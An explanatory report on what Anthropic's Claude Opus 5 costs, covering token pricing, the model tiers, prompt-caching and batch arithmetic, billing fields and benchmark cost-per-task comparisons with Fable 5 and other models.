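# Claude Opus 5: what it costs and where it fits among Anthropic's models

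## What Anthropic sold before Opus 5, and what the release changed

Claude Opus 5 is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text and computer code. The AI company Anthropic released it on 24 July 2026. It costs $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $25 per million that it writes. On the day of the release, Anthropic made it the default model on Claude Max, the more expensive of its two main plans for individuals at the time, and the strongest model available on Claude Pro, the cheaper one. Anthropic claimed in its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, that the model comes close to the intelligence of Claude Fable 5, released about six weeks earlier, "at half the price".

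Anthropic released a successor to Opus 5, Opus 5.5, on 22 September 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the new model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5.

Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5, but whether that saved a buyer money depended on what they had been paying before. Working that out requires knowing how Anthropic charges and what else it was selling that July.

### Tokens and the two ways of paying

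A token is often a whole word or part of one. *Pricing*, Anthropic's price page for developers, gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, per token, though the count varies with the language and the kind of content. A thousand English words are therefore about 1,300 tokens. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF about 125,000.

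One token costs so little that sellers quote prices per million, usually as a pair. "$5/$25" means $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Input is everything the customer sends, including the question, any accompanying documents and, in a long conversation, the earlier exchanges, which are resent. Output is everything the model produces, including its reasoning before it answers.

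Input and output have separate prices because jobs use them in very different proportions. A request to check a long contract for one clause is nearly all input, while a request to write a program from a one-line description is nearly all output, so a single rate would overcharge the first customer and undercharge the second. Output costs five times as much as input at the standard rate of every model on Anthropic's price page. Anthropic gives no reason there, but engineers usually explain the higher price of output by how the models run. A model can process the tokens of a prompt together, but it writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token needs another pass through the network.

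Suppose someone asks Opus 5 to summarize a 3,000-word report in 300 words. The report is roughly 4,000 input tokens, which cost 2 cents, and the summary is roughly 400 output tokens, which cost 1 cent. Before any charge for reasoning, the summary makes up a third of the 3-cent bill, though it is only a tenth as long as the report.

Customers who pay by the token mostly do so through the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a model. Subscribers instead pay a flat monthly fee to use Claude in Anthropic's apps and its coding tool, Claude Code, up to a usage limit. When Opus 5 came out, Pro cost $20 a month and Max started at $100. Subscribers don't pay token prices for ordinary use, but their choice of model still matters. In *Choosing the right Claude model*, a short guide for subscribers, Anthropic warns that models use up the limit at different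 rates, and that using a strong model on an easy task uses up the allowance for no gain. Subscribers can also prepay for usage credits, which they spend at token prices on anything the plan leaves out.

Token prices directly affect only API customers and subscribers who buy credits. For other subscribers, the change on 24 July was the model included in their monthly fee.

### The five tiers

Anthropic sells its models in named lines, or tiers, and numbers the versions within each. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are successive versions in one tier, while Opus 5 and Fable 5 belong to different tiers. In July 2026 there were five:

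- Haiku is the fastest and cheapest tier, for simple tasks.
- Sonnet costs more than Haiku and aims at a balance of speed and ability for most routine business use.
- Opus is for complex reasoning, long coding jobs and professional work, and until June 2026 it was the most capable tier on general sale.
- Fable sits above Opus in both ability and price, and carries stricter safeguards.
- Mythos matches Fable in ability but has some of those safeguards lifted, and only organisations that Anthropic approves can use it.

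Anthropic's *Claude models explained* describes the tiers as different balances of intelligence, speed and cost. It puts Mythos and Fable under one heading, which makes sense because Anthropic told customers when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 that the two were the same underlying model.

Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 in its safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. They look for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and Anthropic told the user. Anthropic's early data showed no such handover in more than 95% of sessions, and the company said that Fable 5 performed in effect as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing, a programme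 that gives Anthropic's strongest models to people who defend critical software against attack. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the Fable launch was the first time the general public could use a model of this class, which Anthropic had initially thought too dangerous to release.

Both models cost $10/$50. That was less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model released in April, but most customers had never been able to buy that model. For them, the more relevant comparison was with Opus 4.8, and the new price was exactly double, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out on the day of the release. The summary that cost 3 cents on Opus 4.8 cost 6 cents on Fable 5. Because Anthropic could not predict demand, it planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription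 plans only until 22 June and to require usage credits after that, but a suspension of both models soon disrupted the schedule.

For the first time, customers who wanted Anthropic's best publicly available model had to pay more than the Opus price.

### The price of Opus from 2025 to July 2026

That Opus price had itself been much higher a year earlier.

| Model | Released | Token price | Other changes that affected cost |
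|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | $15/$75 | None |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | $15/$75 | None |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5/$25 | Looser usage limits for subscribers |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $5/$25 | Higher rate for very long prompts at launch |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | $5/$25 | Same text can count as more tokens |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | $5/$25 | Cheaper fast mode |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | $5/$25 | None to the rates |

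When Anthropic released Opus 4, it described the $15/$75 price as consistent with earlier Opus models, and Opus 3 had cost the same. The one real cut came with Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presented the new price as a way to bring Opus to more users and quoted an early customer who said the tier had previously been "cost prohibitive". *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*, from the news site The Decoder, attributed the cut to growing price pressure in the market, which is compatible with Anthropic's account. At the old rates, the 3-cent summary would have cost 9 cents.

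At the same time, Anthropic removed the special caps on Opus use for subscribers. It also raised the limits on Max and on Team Premium, a plan for organisations, so that subscribers would get about as many Opus tokens as they used to get Sonnet tokens. This probably did as much as the token price to make Opus a model for daily work, since subscribers had to ration it under the old caps.

The cut applied only to the new model. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list that took effect on 12 May 2026, lists Opus 3, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 at $15/$75, and Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 at $5/$25. A business that had stayed on Opus 4.1 was therefore paying three times the price of the newer models. Anthropic's customers have tended to get better value by moving to a new version, and Opus 5 continued that pattern.

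From November 2025 the token price stayed the same through four more releases, but what customers paid for a given piece of work changed somewhat. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic charged $10/$37.50 on prompts of more than 200,000 tokens, a surcharge it had dropped by the time of the May price list. Opus 4.7 introduced a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic warned that the same input could now come to between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content, and that the model also reasons at greater length on its higher effort settings, which control how much work it puts into a task. At the top of that range, the 3-cent summary costs 4 cents, even though the price list is unchanged. Anthropic also found that the model needed fewer tokens to reach a given score on one of the company's own coding tests, but it still advised customers to measure the difference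 on their own work.

The higher token count seems to have carried over to Opus 5. When a developer lets Claude run commands on a computer, the request includes a standard description of the command tool. Anthropic says this adds 244 tokens on Opus 4.6 and 325 on Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, a third more. If the description is worded the same for each model, the newer models still split text into more tokens. At the same $5/$25 rates, the same text may therefore cost more on Opus 5 than on Opus 4.5 or 4.6. There seems to be no such difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

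### What changed in July

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, it called the model a "modest but tangible improvement." It said it was developing models that would offer many of Opus's capabilities at a lower cost. It also planned to release a class of model more intelligent than Opus within weeks, once the safeguards were ready.

Fable 5 fulfilled the plan for a higher class within about two weeks. Opus 5 is less clearly the promised cheaper alternative to Opus, because it costs the same as Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, released at the end of June, fits that description better, since Sonnet is the cheaper tier. Opus 5 gave Opus customers much of the higher class's ability at the price they already paid.

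It follows that the release was not a price cut. Anthropic did not present it as one in the body of its announcement, where it wrote of improved performance "for the same cost as its predecessor". The word "half" in the opening lines compares Opus 5 with a model from another tier, and what it was worth depended on where a customer started:

- Someone who was using Fable 5, and found that Opus 5 did the job as well, would pay half as much per token.
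- Someone on Opus 4.8 would pay the same per token for a more capable model.
- Someone on Sonnet who moved up to Opus 5 would pay more per token than before.

These are all prices per token. The cost of completing a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, which can differ widely between models with the same token price.

Press coverage of the launch tended to compare Opus 5 with Fable. The Decoder read the release as a response to price pressure from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from Chinese competitors, while noting that prices had not changed since Opus 4.8. That is a fair reading, since a seller can respond to a cheaper rival by offering a better product at the same price. The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* described Opus 5 as filling the gap between the expensive Fable tier and the cheaper Sonnet tier. Opus 4.8 already filled that gap at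 the same price, but the arrival of Fable 5 had left Opus as the second-best model on general sale, and customers had some reason to wonder what it was now for. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the line as back in its role as a workhorse for everyday use, the view most reviewers settled on.

In its announcement, Anthropic reported leading scores for Opus 5 on several tests of coding and office work, but said the model remained behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. Fast mode, which runs the model at about 2.5 times the normal speed, costs twice the base price, as it did on Opus 4.8. The safety classifiers are less restrictive than those on Fable 5, and Anthropic estimates that they intervene about 85% less often. Anthropic doesn't require business customers to let it keep their Opus 5 data, but it keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to help it detect misuse. A company with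 strict data rules might therefore choose Opus 5 over Fable 5 regardless of price.

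## Working out a bill for Opus 5

The two headline rates, $5 and $25, are enough to work out the cost of a single question and answer. In longer jobs, a program may send the model much the same material dozens of times, and the bill then depends heavily on caching. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer. With caching on, Anthropic stores the result for a short time. If the next prompt opens with exactly the same text, Anthropic reuses the stored result and charges a tenth of the input price for that part. Storing the text costs somewhat more than sending it without caching.

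Anthropic listed these prices for Opus 5 in a rate card dated 31 August 2026:

| Kind of token | Price per million | Multiple of the input price |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $5 | 1 |
| Cache write, kept for five minutes | $6.25 | 1.25 |
| Cache write, kept for one hour | $10 | 2 |
| Cache read | $0.50 | 0.1 |
| Output, including reasoning | $25 | 5 |

The rates are the same for prompts of any length, up to the model's limit of a million tokens.

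To estimate a bill, a customer multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by its price and adds up the results:

Cost in dollars = (5 × fresh input + 6.25 × five-minute writes + 10 × one-hour writes + 0.5 × cache reads + 25 × output) ÷ 1,000,000

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of where coding agents use tokens, uses the same kind of calculation for an earlier Claude model.

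Customers pay the output rate for the model's reasoning even if they leave it out of the response, so a short answer can be expensive. This is more likely to surprise customers on Opus 5 than on earlier versions, because it is the first Opus model to reason by default, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to Claude models. How much it reasons depends on the task and the effort setting.

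### One agent session

An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a file search or a test run, reads the result and decides what to do next. Suppose one session uses 20,000 tokens of fresh input, writes 100,000 to the five-minute cache, reads 2,000,000 from it and produces 30,000 tokens of output.

| | Tokens | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 20,000 | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.10 |
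| Cache writes | 100,000 | $0.625 | $1.25 | $0.50 |
| Cache reads | 2,000,000 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Output | 30,000 | $0.75 | $1.50 | $0.75 |
| Total | 2,150,000 | $2.475 | $4.95 | $11.35 |

In the last column, the tokens in the two cache rows are ordinary input at $5 per million.

Each Fable 5 rate is twice the Opus 5 rate, so Fable 5 costs twice as much if both models use the same number of tokens, which they may not. Caching makes a bigger difference here than the choice of model, since Opus 5 without caching costs more than twice as much as Fable 5 with it.

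A session can read 2,000,000 tokens from a cache after writing only 100,000 to it because each call resends the earlier exchanges. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, each call resends the instructions and every tool result too, with the new material added at the end. If the session consists of 40 calls and each adds 2,500 tokens to the cache, the first call reads nothing from it and the last reads nearly 100,000 tokens. The average is about 50,000, and 40 times 50,000 is 2,000,000.

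Since each call rereads everything before it, total cache reads grow roughly with the square of the number of calls. If the same agent ran for 80 calls instead of 40, its writes, fresh input and output would double, but its reads would quadruple to about 8,000,000. The bill would be about $7, almost three times as much. Once the conversation reaches 100,000 tokens, even a trivial file search costs about 5 cents.

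Studies of coding agents have found the same pattern. *TraceLab* (2026) priced coding sessions at the providers' published rates and found that cache reads, which reread earlier context, made up 59.5% of the cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. In the example above, the shares are about 40%, 29% and 30%, so cache reads may well make up more of the bill in a real session. Their share also rises as the context grows. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) analysed two sets of sessions and found that it rose from 13% to 53% of the total cost in one and from 30% to 73% in the other.

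*TraceLab* also found that the average session cost $9.70 while the median cost $0.61, because a few very long sessions accounted for much of the spending. A team that budgets from the median session could therefore greatly underestimate its bill.

Caching can save more than the 78% in the worked example. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) looked at one organisation's use of Claude Code and found that 99.3% of the prompt tokens it sent to Opus were cache reads. Caching cut the organisation's API cost by 88.6%.

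### When a cache write pays for itself

Sending 100,000 tokens to Opus 5 twice without caching costs $1. With the five-minute cache, the first request costs 62.5 cents and the second 5 cents, for a total of 67.5 cents, so caching saves money after a single read. If the customer never sends the second request, they have wasted 12.5 cents.

The one-hour cache takes two reads to save money. Writing the same text to the cache costs $1, and reading it once brings the total to $1.05, slightly more than the $1 it costs to send the text twice without caching. A second read brings the total to $1.10, compared with $1.50 for sending it three times.

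An agent that works continuously has less need for the one-hour cache, because each read resets the cache's lifetime at no extra charge. A five-minute cache can last all day if requests arrive less than five minutes apart. The one-hour cache is for work with longer pauses, such as a conversation in which the user takes ten minutes to reply.

### Batch processing, Fast mode and location

Four options change the rates in the price list. Each multiplies the cache prices by the same factor as the input and output prices, so a customer can easily apply it to a whole bill. One way is to convert every token into its equivalent in fresh input. *Context Has a Price* (2026) does this, although its formula has no separate term for cache writes. The worked session is equivalent to 495,000 tokens of fresh input, which a customer can multiply by whatever input price applies.

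| Option | Token price | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $5/$25 | $2.475 |
| Batch processing | $2.50/$12.50 | $1.24 in theory |
| US-only processing | $5.50/$27.50 | $2.72 |
| Batch and US-only | $2.75/$13.75 | $1.36 in theory |
| Amazon's GovCloud | $6/$30 | $2.97 |
| Fast mode | $10/$50 | $4.95 |
| Fast mode and US-only | $11/$55 | $5.45 |

Batch processing halves the price for customers who can wait. They submit many requests together, and Anthropic works through them in any order, commonly taking between five minutes and an hour. This works well for independent tasks like the 3-cent report summaries described earlier. Ten thousand of them would cost $150 instead of $300. The batch figures in the table are theoretical, though, because an agent needs each answer before it can take the next step.

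Caching and the batch discount can apply to the same request, but Anthropic provides cache reads in a batch only on a "best-effort basis", according to *Prompt caching*, because requests may run at the same time. For a batch whose requests share a long opening, Anthropic recommends first sending one request that writes the opening to the one-hour cache, then submitting the rest once it has finished. The rate card for Amazon Bedrock, the cloud service through which Amazon sells Claude, lists no cache prices for batch work.

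The US-only option guarantees that the model runs on computers in the United States and adds 10% to every token price. You can use it with either batch processing or Fast mode. Prices on GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for US government work, are 20% above standard, with cache writes at $7.50 and $12, cache reads at $0.60 and batch work at $3/$15.

Fast mode mainly speeds up the writing of an answer, not the wait before the first word. Anthropic's *Fast mode* says the model's abilities stay the same. Fast mode doesn't work with batch processing, and for Opus 5 it is available only through Anthropic's own API, so not on GovCloud. API customers have to request access because it is still a research preview on Opus 5.

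Opus 5 in Fast mode costs the same as Fable 5 at normal speed, which is $4.95 for this session. A customer willing to pay double the normal-speed Opus 5 price can get either faster answers or the higher-tier model.

Fast mode used to cost $30/$150 on Opus 4.7, six times the model's standard price. The worked session would have come to $14.85 at that rate. Anthropic cut the price to $10/$50 when it released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, and kept it there for Opus 5. It withdrew Fast mode from Opus 4.7 on the day it released Opus 5.

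Fast mode in Claude Code costs less if the customer turns it on at the start of a conversation. Turning it on for the first time partway through makes the existing cache useless, so the customer pays for the whole conversation again at the Fast mode rate. With 100,000 tokens of history, that costs at least $1, compared with 5 cents to read the same history from the standard cache.

### What inflates a bill

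Any change near the beginning of a prompt has the same effect. The new prompt has to match the stored text exactly from the first token, and nothing after the first difference counts as a match. Claude requests start with the tool descriptions, then the system prompt (the general instructions), then the conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* warns that adding even one sentence to the system prompt forces the model to process it and the entire conversation again.

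In the worked session, a change like this near the end would turn a 5-cent cache read of 100,000 tokens into a 62.5-cent cache write, adding 57.5 cents, or almost a quarter of the bill. Changing the effort setting can also force a new cache write, and switching models always does, because each model has its own cache.

*Silent and Costly* (2026), which deals with faulty caching in agents, describes the usual prompt as a stable opening followed by a growing history, with only the latest message changing. Problems arise when something that varies gets into the part that should be stable. In Anthropic's example, a developer puts the current time in the last block of a prompt and marks that block as the end of the text to store. The time is different in the next request, so nothing matches, and Anthropic charges for a new write each time and never for a read. If this turned every read in the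 worked session into a write, the bill would be $13.98, more than the session would cost without caching. Placing the marker before the part that varies fixes the problem.

*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) similarly recommends keeping content that no later session will reuse, such as tool results, out of the cached part of the prompt. In its tests of 500 agent sessions on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, caching lowered the cost on all four.

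If a prompt is too short to store, the API charges the ordinary input price and gives no error message. Anthropic's *migration guide* puts the minimum for Opus 5 at 512 tokens, half the minimum for Opus 4.8, so some short prompts became cheaper to reuse without any change to the customer's code.

#### Changing tools during a conversation

Anthropic released mid-conversation tool changes alongside Opus 5 as a partial remedy for broken caches. Tool descriptions come first in the prompt, so adding a tool mid-session used to invalidate the entire cache. Now the developer can leave the original list alone and add a message at the end of the conversation that specifies which tool to add or remove. Everything before that message still matches the cache, so the developer pays the full input rate only for the new text. With 100,000 tokens of history, this avoids the 57.5-cent penalty each time the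 tools change. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes the same kind of message for Claude models on Amazon's platform.

The feature was in beta at launch and also worked on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It covers only tools, but developers can make some other changes in a similar way without losing the cache. Since Opus 4.8, they have been able to add new general instructions as a message at the end, and since September 2026 they have been able to change the effort setting on Opus 5 the same way. No similar method preserves the cache when a customer switches models.

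#### Expired caches

A cache can also expire when the text in it hasn't changed. The five-minute limit starts when a request begins, so if Opus 5 takes four minutes to finish an answer, the user has about one minute to reply. If the reply comes later, 100,000 tokens cost 62.5 cents instead of 5 cents, just as they would if a change had broken the cache.

Using the one-hour cache for the whole worked session would add 37.5 cents to the bill. This saves money if it prevents even one expiry after the conversation has passed about 65,000 tokens. Before that point, storing the text again is cheaper. Claude Code chooses between the caches automatically. For the main conversation, it uses the one-hour cache for subscribers within their plan's limit and the five-minute cache for customers who pay by the token, including subscribers who have moved on to usage credits. Customers can override either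 setting.

#### Tools and web searches

Tool descriptions count as input on every call, whether or not the model uses the tools. Anthropic gives the example of an agent connected to five outside services, including GitHub and Slack, whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation begins. On Opus 5, storing these descriptions costs 34 cents, and they add 2.75 cents to each later call. Over 40 calls this comes to about $1.42, which would raise the cost of the worked session by more than half.

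A developer can avoid most of this by letting the model search for tools and load each description only when it needs it. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* explains that these descriptions go into the conversation where the model finds them, so the earlier text doesn't change and the cache stays intact.

Web searches carry a separate fee of $10 per 1,000, or 1 cent each, and failed searches are free. The results also count as input tokens when they arrive and on every later turn. Opening a web page carries no fee, but a long document can cost far more than a search. A research paper of 125,000 tokens costs 78 cents to cache and about 6 cents on each call after that. Developers can cap the length of pages the model opens. Turning web search on or off during a session invalidates the cache for everything except the tool descriptions, so it is better to decide at the start whether the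 session needs it.

### Checking the estimate

Every API response includes a set of usage figures, which a customer can put straight into the formula. Anthropic prints a sample from a call that included one web search. At Opus 5 prices, assuming a five-minute cache, it works out as follows:

| Field | Count | Cost on Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| `input_tokens` | 105 | $0.0005 |
| `cache_creation_input_tokens` | 7,345 | $0.0459 |
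| `cache_read_input_tokens` | 7,123 | $0.0036 |
| `output_tokens` | 6,039 | $0.1510 |
| `web_search_requests` | 1 | $0.0100 |
| Total | | $0.2110 |

Output makes up more than 70% of this bill, as expected for a single call with little history to reread. For an agent session, the customer totals each field across all calls before applying the prices.

The `input_tokens` field leaves out tokens that the request wrote to the cache or read from it, so its name is misleading. In the worked session, the field would total 20,000 tokens, when the true input was 2,120,000. Anyone who took it for the whole input would expect to pay 85 cents, about a third of the actual bill.

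Some other fields help to explain a discrepancy:

- `thinking_tokens` is the part of the output that the model spent on reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record its introduction in May. `output_tokens` already includes these tokens, so adding them again would count them twice.
- `cache_creation` separates five-minute writes from one-hour writes, which have different prices. A customer who asked only for one-hour writes may still see some five-minute ones, because Anthropic stores the results of web searches that way automatically.
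- `speed` and `inference_geo` indicate whether the request ran in Fast mode and where Anthropic processed it.

If the number of tokens written to the cache stays high across calls, something near the start of the prompt is probably changing. If the written and read counts are both zero, caching didn't happen, perhaps because the prompt was too short. Developers can also ask the API to compare a request with the previous one and report where the prompts diverged. In Claude Code, the `/usage` command shows how much of the current session came from the cache and, where possible, why the last miss occurred.

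## Testing the claim of near-Fable performance at half the price

Anthropic claimed at launch that Opus 5 is almost as capable as Fable 5 and costs half as much. Testers can check the claim about ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to several models. Opus 5 does cost half as much per token, but the cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens each model uses.

At half the price per token, Opus 5 costs three-quarters as much as Fable 5 if it uses 50% more tokens, and the same amount if it uses twice as many.

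### How equal token prices can hide unequal bills

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had the same token price, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task. The article gives no source for the figure. It may come from a community comparison described in The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6*, where 483 submissions showed an average increase of 37.4 percent in both tokens and cost per request.

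The main cause was the new tokenizer, which Anthropic had warned could produce up to 35% more tokens. The developer Abhishek Ray measured an average increase of 32.5% for material from real Claude Code sessions and an increase of 47% for technical documentation, while Chinese and Japanese text barely changed. A team working on code in English could therefore expect an increase near the top of Anthropic's range or above it.

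Actual bills seem to have risen by less. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville analyzed more than a million OpenRouter requests from customers who had moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. He measured cost against OpenRouter's own token count, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's tokenizer. Anthropic's count rose by 32% to 45%, but the cost of the same amount of text rose by only 12% to 27% for prompts above 2,000 tokens. For shorter prompts, the cost fell slightly because Opus 4.7 gave much shorter answers.

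Summerville credits caching for the difference. In the longest prompts, 93% of the extra tokens were cheap cache reads. That can't fully explain it, since a third more of every kind of token would still raise the bill by a third. These customers probably also read a larger share of their prompts from the cache after the switch.

The 30 to 40 percent figure therefore predicts the token count of a given text better than it predicts the cost of a finished task. None of these measurements recorded whether the model completed the task.

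Some users had another reason for higher bills. Claude Code's default effort setting for Opus 4.7 was xhigh, a new level between high and max, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. Someone who switched to Opus 4.7 may have changed the effort setting too without noticing.

Anthropic says Opus 5 has the same tokenizer as Opus 4.7, but a model can also use more tokens because it reasons for longer or takes more steps. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, found in *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) that at max effort, Sonnet 5 cost about 15% more per task than Opus 4.8, even though its standard token price of $3/$15 is 40% lower. The difference was entirely because Sonnet 5 used more tokens.

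### What the benchmarks found

CursorBench 3.2 is one of the few tests with both a score and a dollar cost for each model. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tests models on coding tasks in its own harness, the software that gives a model its task and carries out its commands. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the results with Fable 5 set to max effort, and Anthropic says Opus 5's score was also at max effort.

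| | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 70% | 70.5% |
| Cost per task | $8.23 | $17.32 |
| Cost per solved task | $11.76 | $24.57 |

The last row shows the cost per solved task, which is the cost per task divided by the score, if the score is treated as the share of tasks solved. This figure includes the cost of failed attempts because customers pay for those too.

On 200 such tasks, Opus 5 would solve 140 for $1,646 and Fable 5 would solve 141 for $3,464. Fable 5 therefore makes sense here only if solving one more task is worth an extra $1,818. But a half-point difference is too small to rank the models. Cursor also provided an endorsement for Anthropic's launch announcement, though that gives it no obvious reason to favour one Claude model over another.

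The claim holds up well on CursorBench. Other benchmarks test different kinds of work. Most of the scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model.

| Test | What the model has to do | Who ran it on Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | Solve hard technical problems from a command line | Harbor, an outside evaluator | 43.3% | 33.8% | 21.1% | 34.4% |
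| DeepSWE v1.1 | Complete long software projects | Anthropic | 68.8% | 69.7% | 59.0% | 72.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer with mouse and keyboard | Anthropic | 70.6% | 66.1% | 55.7% | 62.6% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business processes across several apps | Zapier, a maker of automation software | 26.0% | 17.4% | 17.0% | 18.1% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce documents, slides and spreadsheets | Artificial Analysis | 1,861 | 1,747 | 1,593 | 1,736 |
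| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules of unfamiliar games | ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation | 30.2% | No result | 1.5% | 7.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's competing model at the time.

#### Frontier-Bench and the two scores for Opus 4.8

Frontier-Bench has 74 tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and computer-aided design. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on it by almost ten points, its clearest win over the higher tier in coding.

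Opus 4.8 has two reported scores, 21.1% from Harbor's runs and 18.7% from Anthropic's, which used a harness called mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic's runs also gave 44.4% for Opus 5, 33.7% for Fable 5 and 37.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its Fable 5 score often appears next to Harbor's 43.3% for Opus 5, but mixing the two sets makes little difference here because Harbor's score for Fable 5 was almost the same as Anthropic's. Opus 5 more than doubled the score of Opus 4.8 in both sets of runs.

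The result for Fable 5 needs more caution because its safety classifiers intervened in 26% of attempts in Anthropic's runs and passed the work to Opus 4.8, a much weaker model on this test. Opus 5's classifiers intervened in only 4%. If the affected Fable 5 attempts scored no better than Opus 4.8 usually does, the remaining attempts would have averaged about 39%, still below Opus 5 but about half as far behind. This estimate is rough, since the flagged tasks may have been unusually hard or easy. Customers would have met the same interventions, so Fable 5's score of 33.7% is a fair measure of the product they were paying for, though a poorer measure of what the underlying model can do.

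#### Computer use and business processes

In OSWorld 2.0, the model works on a live Ubuntu desktop and can take up to 500 actions per task. Anthropic, which ran the comparison itself, says that Opus 5 passed Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost. Since Opus 5's tokens cost half as much, it must have used about a third fewer of them. If the same held for a customer's own computer-use tasks, "half the price" would understate the saving.

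AutomationBench is stricter than most tests of office work. In the example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to mark a deal as won and tell the right team. The customer database contains three companies with similar names, the exchange-rate table has an outdated row, and the rule for choosing the team is in an email that the instructions don't mention. Software checks the final state of every record and message, and a single mistake fails the task.

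Anthropic reports scores from Zapier's leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks. Opus 5 completed 26.0% of them at max effort and 24% at medium effort. At medium effort it cost 89 cents per task, which Anthropic says was less than half the cost of Fable 5, so Fable 5 must have cost more than $1.78 per task. Fable 5 completed 17.4% of the tasks, so each completed task cost more than $10, compared with $3.71 for Opus 5 at medium effort. Zapier says that scores usually vary by less than 1% from run to run, so chance is unlikely to explain Opus 5's lead.

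But Opus 5, though the best model on the leaderboard at launch, still failed about three-quarters of the tasks, so few businesses would have let it do such work unchecked.

#### Professional documents and unfamiliar games

GDPval-AA v2 uses 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Judges compare two pieces of work without knowing which models produced them, and the benchmark converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5's 114-point lead over a model with twice the token price corresponds to winning about two comparisons out of three.

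ARC-AGI-3 puts the model into games without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) confirms the score of 30.2%, almost four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort because it had little time before the release. The run cost $20,700, compared with $25,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The result was probably the most surprising of the launch, but it can't support the claim of near-Fable performance because there is no Fable 5 score to compare it with.

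### What independent testers paid

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. It worked with Anthropic to test Opus 5 before the release, but ran the tests itself and applied them to competitors too. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gives these costs per task:

| Model | Index score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, max effort | 61 | $2.03 |
| Fable 5, max effort | 60 | $2.75 |
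| Opus 4.8, max effort | 56 | $1.80 |
| Sonnet 5, max effort | 53 | $1.53 |

The Sonnet 5 score is from its launch in June. Opus 5's one-point lead over Fable 5 is effectively a tie, so the index supports the claim of near-Fable performance. Opus 5 cost 26% less than Fable 5, about half the saving expected from its token price.

Dividing Opus 5's cost by Fable 5's and doubling the result roughly gives Opus 5's token use relative to Fable 5's, with each kind of token weighted by its price.

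| Test | Opus 5 effort | Opus 5 cost per task | Fable 5 cost per task | Opus 5 cost as a share of Fable 5's | Tokens used, relative to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | Max | $8.23 | $17.32 | 48% | 0.95 |
| Intelligence Index | Max | $2.03 | $2.75 | 74% | 1.48 |
| AA-Briefcase | Max | $17.79 | $22.30 | 80% | 1.60 |
| AA-Briefcase | High | $10.41 | $22.30 | 47% | 0.93 |

AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects, may require a model to read thousands of files before writing a report or building a spreadsheet. The figures in the last column are estimates. On the Intelligence Index, for example, Opus 4.8 did some of Fable 5's work at half the token price.

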